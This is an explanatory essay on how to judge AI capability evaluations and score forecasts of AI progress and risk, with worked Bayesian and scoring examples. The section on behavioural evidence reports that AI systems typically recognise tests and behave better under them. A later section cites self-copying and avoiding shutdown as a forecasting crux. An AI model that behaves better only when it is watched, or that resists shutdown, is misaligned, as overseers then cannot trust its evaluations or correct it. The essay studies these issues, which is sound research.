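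METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The choice of baseline can also decide the result. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic's policy sets the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period for Anthropic. If the fastest earlier rate was 20% above that average, METR's ratio of 1.9 falls to 1.6. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, takes the report to show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In the filing for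 its share sale, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Anthropic's earlier report, from February, had a more basic weakness. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and METR's own research had shown how badly people judge such things. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) starts by assessing whether the report contains enough information to support each claim. A reader can do the same before checking the arithmetic.

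### Does behaviour prove less about a language model?

When a person solves a page of unfamiliar arithmetic problems, we conclude that they can do arithmetic. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, an abstract from the 2026 ICML conference, argues that the same answers are weaker evidence about how a language model works. Psychology, neuroscience and evolutionary biology have narrowed down the strategies a human mind is likely to use, and researchers know how attention, motivation and limited memory affect people's performance. They know much less about the strategies a model might have learned, or about how formatting, the splitting of text into tokens, and training data affect its answers.

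Suppose people with a skill pass a test 80% of the time and people without it pass 1% of the time. A pass then has a Bayes factor of 80 in favor of the skill. For a language model, an awkward format might lower the 80% to 60%, and unknown shortcuts might raise the 1% to 20%. The factor is then 3, and a pass raises a 50% prior to 75% instead of 99%. Most of the drop in the factor comes from the shortcuts. Uncertainty about a model's strategies matters because a model that lacks the skill could get the right answers in many other ways.

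The abstract proposes mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, as the remedy. But better behavioural tests can also recover much of the lost evidential strength. A researcher who suspects a shortcut can change the wording, numbers or setting so that the shortcut would fail. If a model with the skill passes the altered test 80% of the time and a model using the shortcut passes 10% of the time, a pass raises the factor from 3 to 24. The argument is strong against drawing conclusions from one standard benchmark, but weaker against drawing them from a series of tests designed to rule out particular shortcuts.

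Evidence from inside a model is open to similar doubts. A tool might find a pattern of activity that correlates with correct addition, but the model may not use that pattern to add. If the tool finds such a pattern in 90% of models that use a real procedure and in 30% of those that don't, the Bayes factor for finding one is also 3. To test whether a model uses the pattern, researchers usually have to intervene on it and see whether the answers change, so the evidence again depends partly on behaviour.

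How much this matters depends on the claim. The abstract is about how a model gets its answers. For an existence claim, the method makes no difference. If a model has broken into a secure network, then it can break into one, whatever it was doing internally. Internal evidence is more valuable for predicting what a model will do in untested conditions, especially if it can tell when it is being tested.

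METR's 2026 progress report says that AI systems typically recognise when they are being tested and choose to behave better. Suppose that one model behaves safely in 99% of tests because it is safe, and another in 95% because it recognises them. A safe result is only 1.04 times as likely from the first model as from the second. A tool that detected whether a model recognised a test could distinguish the two far better, and METR is exploring probes of models' internal activity and monitoring of their reasoning for this purpose.

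### What reporting standards ask for

Three documents turn parts of this into requirements or advice for people who publish results. STREAM, a 2025 standard by McCaslin and colleagues, covers evaluations of chemical and biological dangers. Under the standard, developers should explain which threat a test is relevant to, how they built and graded it, which version of the model they tested, how they elicited its abilities, how people performed on the same test, and how the results led to their conclusion. With those details, a reader could judge whether a failure meant anything and how far the test was from the real danger.

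The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI applies to companies that sign it. Under its safety chapter, these companies should elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as a realistic misuser could and, in many cases, use independent outside evaluators. They must also give regulators at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random choice matters because examples picked by the company would have the same selection problem as a video of its best run.

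NIST, the US standards institute, published statistical guidance in February 2026 that distinguishes two meanings of a benchmark score, accuracy on the questions in the test and accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. Suppose a model always solves 70 of 100 questions and never solves the other 30. Its accuracy on those 100 questions is exactly 70%, and repeating the test would produce no variation. As an estimate of accuracy on similar questions, though, 70% has an interval from about 61% to 79%. For anyone who plans to use the model on new questions, a report that gives only the variation between repeated runs will make the result look far more certain than it is.

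None of the three would have made METR's redacted evidence public. The EU code comes closest, but its detailed reports go to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary.

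## Scoring forecasts of AI progress and checking their calibration

Better reporting helps people judge a result when it appears. The quality of their probabilities can be checked only after many of the questions they forecast have resolved. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. But questions about nearer-term AI progress have been resolving for years, and enough have now resolved to score the forecasts.

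### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose someone believes that an event has probability q but reports p. The expected Brier score is

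q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The reported probability affects only the last term, which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. If the score were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, someone who believed 30% would expect a score of 0.42 for reporting 30% and a better score, 0.30, for reporting 0%.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better. Its expected value is

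q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this expression with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q, so the log score is proper too.

The Brier and log scores differ most on confident forecasts that turn out wrong. If an event happens, forecasts of 2% and 0.1% have nearly equal Brier scores, 0.96 and 0.998, but their log scores are −3.9 and −6.9. The log score is the better choice for rare disasters, where a risk of 1 in 50 and a risk of 1 in 1,000 call for very different precautions.

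The log score is also directly linked to Bayes' rule. The difference between two forecasters' log scores on an event is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave it, and that ratio is the Bayes factor between their forecasts. Adding up log scores over independent questions is therefore the same as updating on which forecaster to believe. Metaculus scores its bot team this way, using 100 times the logarithm of such a ratio.

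A proper score encourages honesty only in people who want a good score on average. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that someone who wants to finish first may do better by gambling. Suppose an election with even odds will decide the answers to all 20 questions in a contest. An honest forecaster says 50% on every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who treats one candidate's victory as certain scores 0 if right and 1 if wrong. The gambler's average of 0.5 is twice as bad, but the gambler wins the contest half the time. Finishing at the top of a leaderboard is therefore weak evidence of skill when the questions are linked.

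### Calibration and telling cases apart

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carol forecast the same 100 events, of which 20 happen. Ana gives every event 20%. Ben and Carol pick the same 25 events as likely. Of those, 15 happen, as do 5 of the other 75.

| Forecaster | Forecast for the 25 likely events | Forecast for the other 75 | Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 20% | 0.160 | −0.50 |
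| Ben | 60% | 6.7% | 0.107 | −0.35 |
| Carol | 90% | 1% | 0.132 | −0.48 |

Ana and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but Ana's forecasts are useless for deciding which events to prepare for. Carol is badly overconfident and still gets a better Brier score than Ana, because she can tell likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score splits into parts that show this:

Brier score = base uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

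Base uncertainty, here 0.160, is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the overall rate. Discrimination measures how far the actual frequencies in each group are from the overall rate, and calibration error measures how far the forecasts are from those frequencies. Carol's score is base uncertainty minus discrimination plus calibration error, or 0.160 − 0.053 + 0.025 = 0.132. She barely beats Ana on the log score because five events happened that Carol had given only a 1% chance.

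Carol's fault is easier to fix than Ana's because anyone who notices that Carol's 90% forecasts come true 60% of the time can read them as 60%. Ana's forecasts can't be corrected in a similar way.

The usual way to check forecasts of a number, such as a benchmark score, is to find the percentile at which each outcome fell in its forecast distribution. If the forecaster is calibrated, these percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. A cluster near 100 means the forecasts were too low, and clusters at both ends mean they were too narrow.

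Both checks need a lot of data. If events that someone rates at 20% really happen 30% of the time, it takes about 140 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Large platforms have enough questions to do this. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Overall, the forecasts broadly matched how often events happened, but they were biased in one direction or the other in some highly consequential areas. Good calibration across all of a platform's questions therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on AI.

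### The 2022 tournament

The most informative test of AI forecasts so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. The last column of the table is the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

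| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts | Bayes factor for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

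On the Olympiad, the superforecasters' Brier score is (1 − 0.023)², or 0.955, and the experts' is (1 − 0.086)², or 0.835. Both scores are very poor, and they look close. The log scores are −3.77 and −2.45, and the difference of 1.32 is the natural log of the Bayes factor of 3.7. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now be 79% confident in the experts' forecast over the superforecasters'.

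The experts' lead on AI did not extend to the whole tournament. Across all 38 questions, the most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, and the difference wasn't significant. This is partly because the experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. If every question is about AI, a general tendency to expect fast progress can therefore look like expertise.

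Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individually their members failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules predict both well. The comparison also depends on the choice of score, because a no-change rule that gave the Olympiad medal a probability of zero would have a log score of minus infinity.

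Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians showed weak signs of beating the no-change rule, but not of beating trend extrapolation. When several forecasts are averaged, the Brier score of the average equals the forecasters' average score minus the variance of their forecasts. If three people say 10%, 30% and 80%, the average forecast of 40% scores 0.087 better than they do on average, whether or not the event happens. The median can score worse than the forecasters do on average, but a few extreme forecasts hardly affect it.

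Combining forecasts can't remove an error that every forecaster shares, and it can make forecasts worse. Murphy and colleagues note that averaging the probability distributions of well-calibrated people produces a poorly calibrated one. Adding weaker forecasters can also worsen the combined forecast. Wilson reports that in the Metaculus contest of summer 2026, the team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 0.26 points, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08.

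### Four misses or one

If the four AI outcomes in the tournament were independent, their Bayes factors would multiply to about 65. Under the superforecasters' probabilities, the chance of all four occurring would be about 1 in 32,000, and a calibrated forecaster would almost never be that unlucky.

But the outcomes were closely linked, because better language models raised the scores on all four. In the extreme case, any future with an Olympiad medal by 2025 would also have included the three benchmark results. The chance of all four is then the chance of the medal, which was 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts. The combined Bayes factor would fall from 65 to 3.7, because the benchmark results add no evidence once we know about the medal.

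A surprise of 1 in 43 is not enough to show that a forecaster is badly calibrated. A well-calibrated forecaster who makes forecasts in ten unrelated fields has a 21% chance of at least one surprise that large, and people will tend to write about the field where it happened. The four questions give a moderate reason to prefer the experts' view of AI progress. Showing that superforecasters are miscalibrated about AI would take further misses with separate causes, or misses of the same kind in other years.

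### Earlier contests

Forecasters had made the same kind of miss before. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley whose group created MATH, paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted what the best scores on four benchmarks would be each June until 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first predictions with the results. The forecast for MATH was 12.7%, up from 6.9% in 2021, and the score was 50.3%. On MMLU the forecast was 57.1% and the score about 68%. Both results lay in the far tails of the forecasts. Progress was also somewhat faster than expected on a video test, but slower on recognising images altered to fool the model.

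Google's Minerva, the model that scored 50.3% on MATH, came out on the day the question resolved. Until then the record had been about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the same forecast would have been too high.

Hypermind's software also limited how wide a forecast could be. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40% chance this limit explained his miss on MMLU. But he was 90% sure that the MATH result would have exceeded his 95th percentile even without the limit.

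For the second year, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts, and the outcomes fell at his 41st percentile on MATH and his 66th on MMLU. Hypermind's MMLU forecast was again far too low. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) ranks Metaculus about level with Steinhardt, followed by the 2022 tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind. This ranking is weakly supported, because it rests on two questions and was drawn up by one of the forecasters it places at the top. In the tournament's opening stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, and Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better partly because they had heard about Minerva in time.

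Steinhardt also checked the reasons behind his forecasts, which is rarer and probably more useful. Before the results came in, he had listed the likely sources of improvement and how many points each might add. Most did contribute, but he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data.

A test that pools all AI questions can miss a bias like Hypermind's. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 resolved questions and found the outcomes spread evenly over the forecasts' percentiles, as expected if the forecasts were unbiased. But when Prieto split the questions by subject, the forecasts were too low on benchmarks and too high on computing power and the number of AI papers. These errors had cancelled out in the pooled results. Someone who reacted to Steinhardt's first contest by raising every AI forecast would have improved the benchmark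 forecasts and made many of the others worse.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the predictions of 421 people with the results at the end of the year. Most of them had worked or studied in AI, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. As a group, they expected much faster AI progress than the general public did.

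| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
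| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecasts were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The overshoot on SWE-bench Verified was small in percentage points, and Epoch AI treats it as a small error, but a point is harder to gain near the top of a scale. One way to allow for this is to convert scores to log odds, the logarithm of the share right divided by the share wrong. On that measure, progress was about half what forecasters expected on SWE-bench Verified and 1.9 times what they expected on Cybench, so the two errors were about equally large.

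The revenue forecast was worse than any of these. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was partly out of date, and the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given $22 billion from the correct starting point, so the outdated data explains less than half of the error.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The product of these probabilities is 11.7%. Answering 50% to each question would have given 12.5%, so the median forecasts did no better than chance on these questions.

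Forecasters on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, underestimated AI progress more consistently. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd, a panel member, was more bullish than most but forecast only 32% for the end of 2026.

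The panel also underestimated software skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters for METR's time horizon at 80% success at the end of 2026. METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

In late 2025 the median expert forecast a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had between them already solved three. The 95% confidence interval for five out of 15 is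 about 15% to 58%. The question counts the best published score, so the forecast for 2026 was clearly too low, but the result is a poor measure of how much the models had improved.

The largest error was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for AI to solve a famous open problem was about 2054, but OpenAI's proof on fluid flow came in September 2026. Revenue forecasts were again too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

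Forecasters have continued to underestimate progress in mathematics and programming, as well as revenue. But they overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 and public concern about AI, and in a laboratory trial, chatbots helped novices less than most of the 77 forecasters expected. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. Company leaders expected progress too soon. Todd estimates that what they said would take six months took six to 18.

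The panel's record so far probably exaggerates the bias, because results in 2026 can already show that a forecast for 2030 was too low, but not that it was too high. For example, the median LEAP expert expects driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from an estimated 0.27% in late 2024. If that is too optimistic, nobody can score it as a miss until 2030. A fair count would include only questions that have reached their deadlines.

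### What to do after a run of misses

When outcomes keep landing above a forecaster's medians, the forecaster can widen the next forecast, shift it upwards or change the model behind it. The pattern of misses helps show which change is needed. Suppose five outcomes were above the medians by 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 times the forecast's standard deviation. The table compares two possible faults with the hypothesis that nothing was wrong.

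| Possible fault | Bayes factor if the five misses are independent | Bayes factor if one surprise caused them all |
|---|---|---|
| The forecasts were too narrow, and should have been 1.5 times as wide | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| The forecasts were too low by one standard deviation | 55 | 2.2 |

The outcomes here all fell on the same side of the forecasts, so shifting the forecasts fits them much better than widening, which is the right response when outcomes fall too far out on both sides. The size of the shift depends on how closely the misses are linked. Suppose the forecaster had expected beforehand a typical bias of about half a standard deviation in either direction. The five misses would then justify raising the next forecast by 0.72 standard deviations if they were independent, but by only 0.26 if they were all one surprise.

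The shift should apply only to the kind of question that produced the misses. The record supports higher forecasts for mathematics and programming benchmarks but gives no reason to expect more public concern about AI or faster progress in robustness. Forecasters can also overcorrect, as Cotra may have done by raising the forecast for the longest time horizon of 2026 from 24 hours to over 100.

When a forecaster can say what caused the misses, changing the forecasting model is better than shifting the forecasts. Todd names two causes for his misses. One was that he had thought of benchmark gains in percentage points, when a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. A score of 60% can't double, but log odds still work at that level, and the same step in log odds takes an AI model from 60% to about 75%.

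His other mistake was that he often forecast a point halfway between a fast trend and a slow one. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace since 2024 would last. Suppose the fast trend leads to a score of 60% and the slow one to 20%, each give or take 8 points. A forecast centred on 40% puts most of its probability on scores that neither trend leads to. If the result is 60%, a forecast with peaks at 20% and 60% gives that result about twice the probability that a single bell curve with the same average and spread would. Lifland made a similar complaint about Hypermind, where he couldn't combine several curves into one forecast.

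A forecast with two peaks is also simple to update, because each new result gives a Bayes factor for one trend over the other. Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

LEAP's members also raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters by about twice as much as the experts. The median expert predicted that 2030 would be the year a model succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take people eight hours, and the median superforecaster predicted 2028. The horizon at that success rate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, so reaching eight hours takes 2.4 doublings. Even at seven months per doubling, the pace METR originally measured at 50% success, that would happen around September 2027. The median expert is therefore still forecasting a marked slowdown.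 One may happen, but forecasts on this kind of question were too low for several years, so anyone who predicts a slowdown should be able to name its cause.

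## Probabilities for claims that resolve late or never

Participants in the 2022 tournament answered both short-range and long-range questions, so their answers could show whether people who foresaw AI's recent progress also gave higher or lower odds of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute compared people's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was significant.

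With 169 people, a measured correlation of zero has a 95% interval of about ±0.15, so a strong link is unlikely. A weak link could have gone unnoticed, because 38 questions are a noisy measure of skill. If only a quarter of the variation in people's scores came from lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.2 with skill would show up as 0.1. Either way, we can't yet use people's short-range records to decide whom to believe about 2100.

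The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share good arguments, hardly changed either group's forecasts.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by a factor of 9, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 0.99/0.91, or 1.09. Neither answer would be much evidence about extinction. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to test long-range forecasts, and each has a weakness.

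### Near-term questions that divide the camps

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger one. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues spent eight weeks in spring 2023 looking for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. They recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The larger question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The concerned group's median probability fell from 25% to 20% during the project, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

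To find what a crux is worth to someone, take the change in belief that each answer would cause and weight it by the probability of that answer:

expected change = P(yes) × |change after yes| + P(no) × |change after no|

Rosenberg and colleagues give figures for a typical good crux for each side. The last two rows of the table follow from those figures.

| | Concerned participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
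| Probability of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the answer is "yes" | 20% | 20% |
| Probability of catastrophe after "yes" | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Probability of catastrophe after "no" | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Expected change | 7.5 points | 0.95 points |
| Value compared with knowing the outcome | 5% | 9% |

The last row compares how much the answer would improve the person's expected log score with how much an oracle would improve it by revealing whether the catastrophe happens. In each group, at least half the participants had a question that would give at least 5–10% of the oracle's improvement, which is a respectable amount for a question that resolves 70 years earlier.

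A crux can be informative to both sides without bringing them together. People can't expect their own forecast to rise or fall on average, so they can expect the gap to shrink only if they think the answer will surprise the other side. Suppose a sceptic's forecast is 1%, and would rise to 5.5% if AI showed some dangerous ability by 2030 and fall to 0.5% if it didn't. The sceptic gives the ability a 10% chance. Someone whose forecast is 20%, and who gives the ability a 50% chance, expects the sceptic to end up at 3% on average, which closes 2 of the 19 points between them. If they agreed on the ability's chance, neither would expect the other's forecast to move on average.

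The best crux for closing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of participants by about 5%, from 22.7 points to 21.5. AI's near-term economic effects, which people often argue about in public, were a weak crux.

This is less surprising given that both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in most economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. No question that resolves in 2030 can settle much of that disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues also don't know how closely the cruxes are related, so nobody can yet calculate how informative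 several answers would be together.

### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if some other event happens first. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

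The researchers then ran the test and found that models had already matched the virologists. The median respondent had not expected this until after 2030.

A forecaster who puts the overall risk at 0.3% and the risk with the abilities at 1.5% can give the abilities at most a 20% chance of arriving, because the risk without them can't be negative. If the forecaster learned that all of them had arrived, the overall estimate should rise to 1.5%. The virology test was only one of the conditions, so passing it doesn't justify raising the estimate that far.

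With safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of DNA orders, the experts' estimate fell back to 0.4%. A conditional forecast isn't an estimate of cause and effect, so this drop doesn't show that the measures would remove most of the added risk. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, explain why using the example of mask mandates, which governments are more likely to impose when many people are dying.

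Suppose a severe and a mild pandemic are equally likely, and that without a mandate the severe one would kill 400,000 people and the mild one 100,000. A mandate would cut deaths by a quarter in either case, and the government would impose one in 80% of severe pandemics and 20% of mild ones. The correct forecast is 255,000 deaths if the government imposes a mandate and 160,000 if it doesn't. The first number is higher, even though the mandate saves lives, because the government is more likely to impose one when the pandemic is severe. Karger and colleagues recommend asking what would happen if the government imposed the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged.

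METR used conditional forecasts in 2025 to locate a disagreement about AI research. With the Forecasting Research Institute, it asked eight experts and ten superforecasters whether some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Progress meant growth in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms.

| Median probability of a threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
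|---|---|---|
| No condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Most of the gap between the two groups disappears under this condition, so they seem to disagree mainly about whether AI will be able to do such projects. They would have learned little from results on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, because many already expected AI to beat humans on it by 2027.

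No such condition closed the gap between experts and superforecasters on how acceleration would affect society. METR asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates by similar proportions, so they stayed far apart. With so few participants, one or two people could shift these medians a lot, and METR treats the results as only suggestive.

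Later surveys have extended the method. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked its panel about harms under specific scenarios of AI progress, to partly isolate the risk that faster progress adds. As with masks, the isolation can only be partial, because a world with fast progress may differ in other ways that affect the risk.

### Scoring people on each other's forecasts

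When there is no outcome to score against, organisers can score forecasts against other people's forecasts. In reciprocal scoring, they divide forecasters with good records into two separate groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and report honestly, each person's best strategy is to do the same.

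When forecasters are rewarded for agreeing with each other, more than one strategy can be stable. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they agree on how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, or all copy a figure from a quick web search, and none of them would gain by being the only one to change their answer. If everyone knows that at least one of them always works hard, and that anyone who works hard reaches the same answer, they can win only by giving that answer.

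Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that did resolve. In June 2021, they randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and asked them about things like the weather and Covid cases at the end of the month. One group could win prizes for accuracy under ordinary scoring, another could win prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third had no incentive to be accurate. The median scores on the main measure, where lower is better, were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively.

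The difference of 0.01 between the first two groups was not significant (p = 0.40). But its 95% interval, calculated from the reported standard errors, is about ±0.14, which is large compared with the 0.19 by which ordinary scoring improved on no incentive. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, reciprocal scoring was significantly worse than ordinary scoring and produced about two-thirds of the improvement. Reciprocal scoring clearly does better than no incentive, but it may be less accurate than ordinary scoring.

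The method also penalizes forecasters for knowing something others don't. A forecaster who has read an important article in a little-known language has an incentive to ignore it if nobody in the other group will have seen it. Large groups reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

A more serious difficulty for extinction forecasts is that people may be able to predict one another more easily than by studying the evidence. The 2022 tournament published its medians, so a forecaster who wants to match a new group could start from those and adjust slightly. If forecasters did this, their answers would agree closely, but that wouldn't be evidence that they were right.

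Readers can also mistake a forecast of opinion for a probability. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses a question that asked panel members what share of the panel would pick a given scenario as the best match for AI in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the average answers as the scenarios' probabilities, and corrected the wording after critics objected. Someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will pick a scenario would answer 23%, even if they thought that scenario had no chance of being the majority's choice.

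### Checks that need no outcome

Some faults in a series of forecasts are visible before anyone knows the outcome. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, starts from the basic rule of probability that a person's forecast today must equal the average of the forecasts they expect to make later. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 2% chance but expects to raise this to 5% after seeing the next impressive model should raise it now.

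The rule also limits the probability of a large increase. If a forecast of p has probability x of later reaching k times p, the average later forecast is at least x × k × p. That average can't exceed p, so x can't exceed 1/k. Someone at 1% should therefore see at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. Carlsmith suspects that many people who dismiss the risk would not accept those limits if asked.

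A consistent forecast can be more likely to rise than to fall. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance of AGI by some date and a 10% risk of catastrophe if it arrives. Their overall estimate of the risk is 8%. That estimate has an 80% chance of rising to 10% and a 20% chance of falling to zero, so they will probably become more worried.

Lewis (2023) points out in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that this kind of skew is typical of questions about whether something will happen by a deadline. If an event has a 10% chance of happening within ten weeks, spread evenly across them, the probability falls to 9.1% after a first week without it. The forecaster should expect a long run of small decreases, balanced by a small chance of a jump to 100%. A steady trend in someone's forecasts is therefore weak evidence of irrationality.

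A second check concerns how much forecasts move, whatever the direction. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show that a rational person's expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. Because no change is predictable on average from earlier ones, the expected sum equals the expected square of the overall change. If the question resolves, a forecast that starts at p ends at 1 with probability p and at 0 otherwise, so

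expected movement = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If the question stays open, a forecaster's probability is expected to move less. A forecaster whose probability swings widely for years, but who remains as uncertain as before, is probably overreacting to news. One who becomes very confident after hardly any movement probably needed little evidence.

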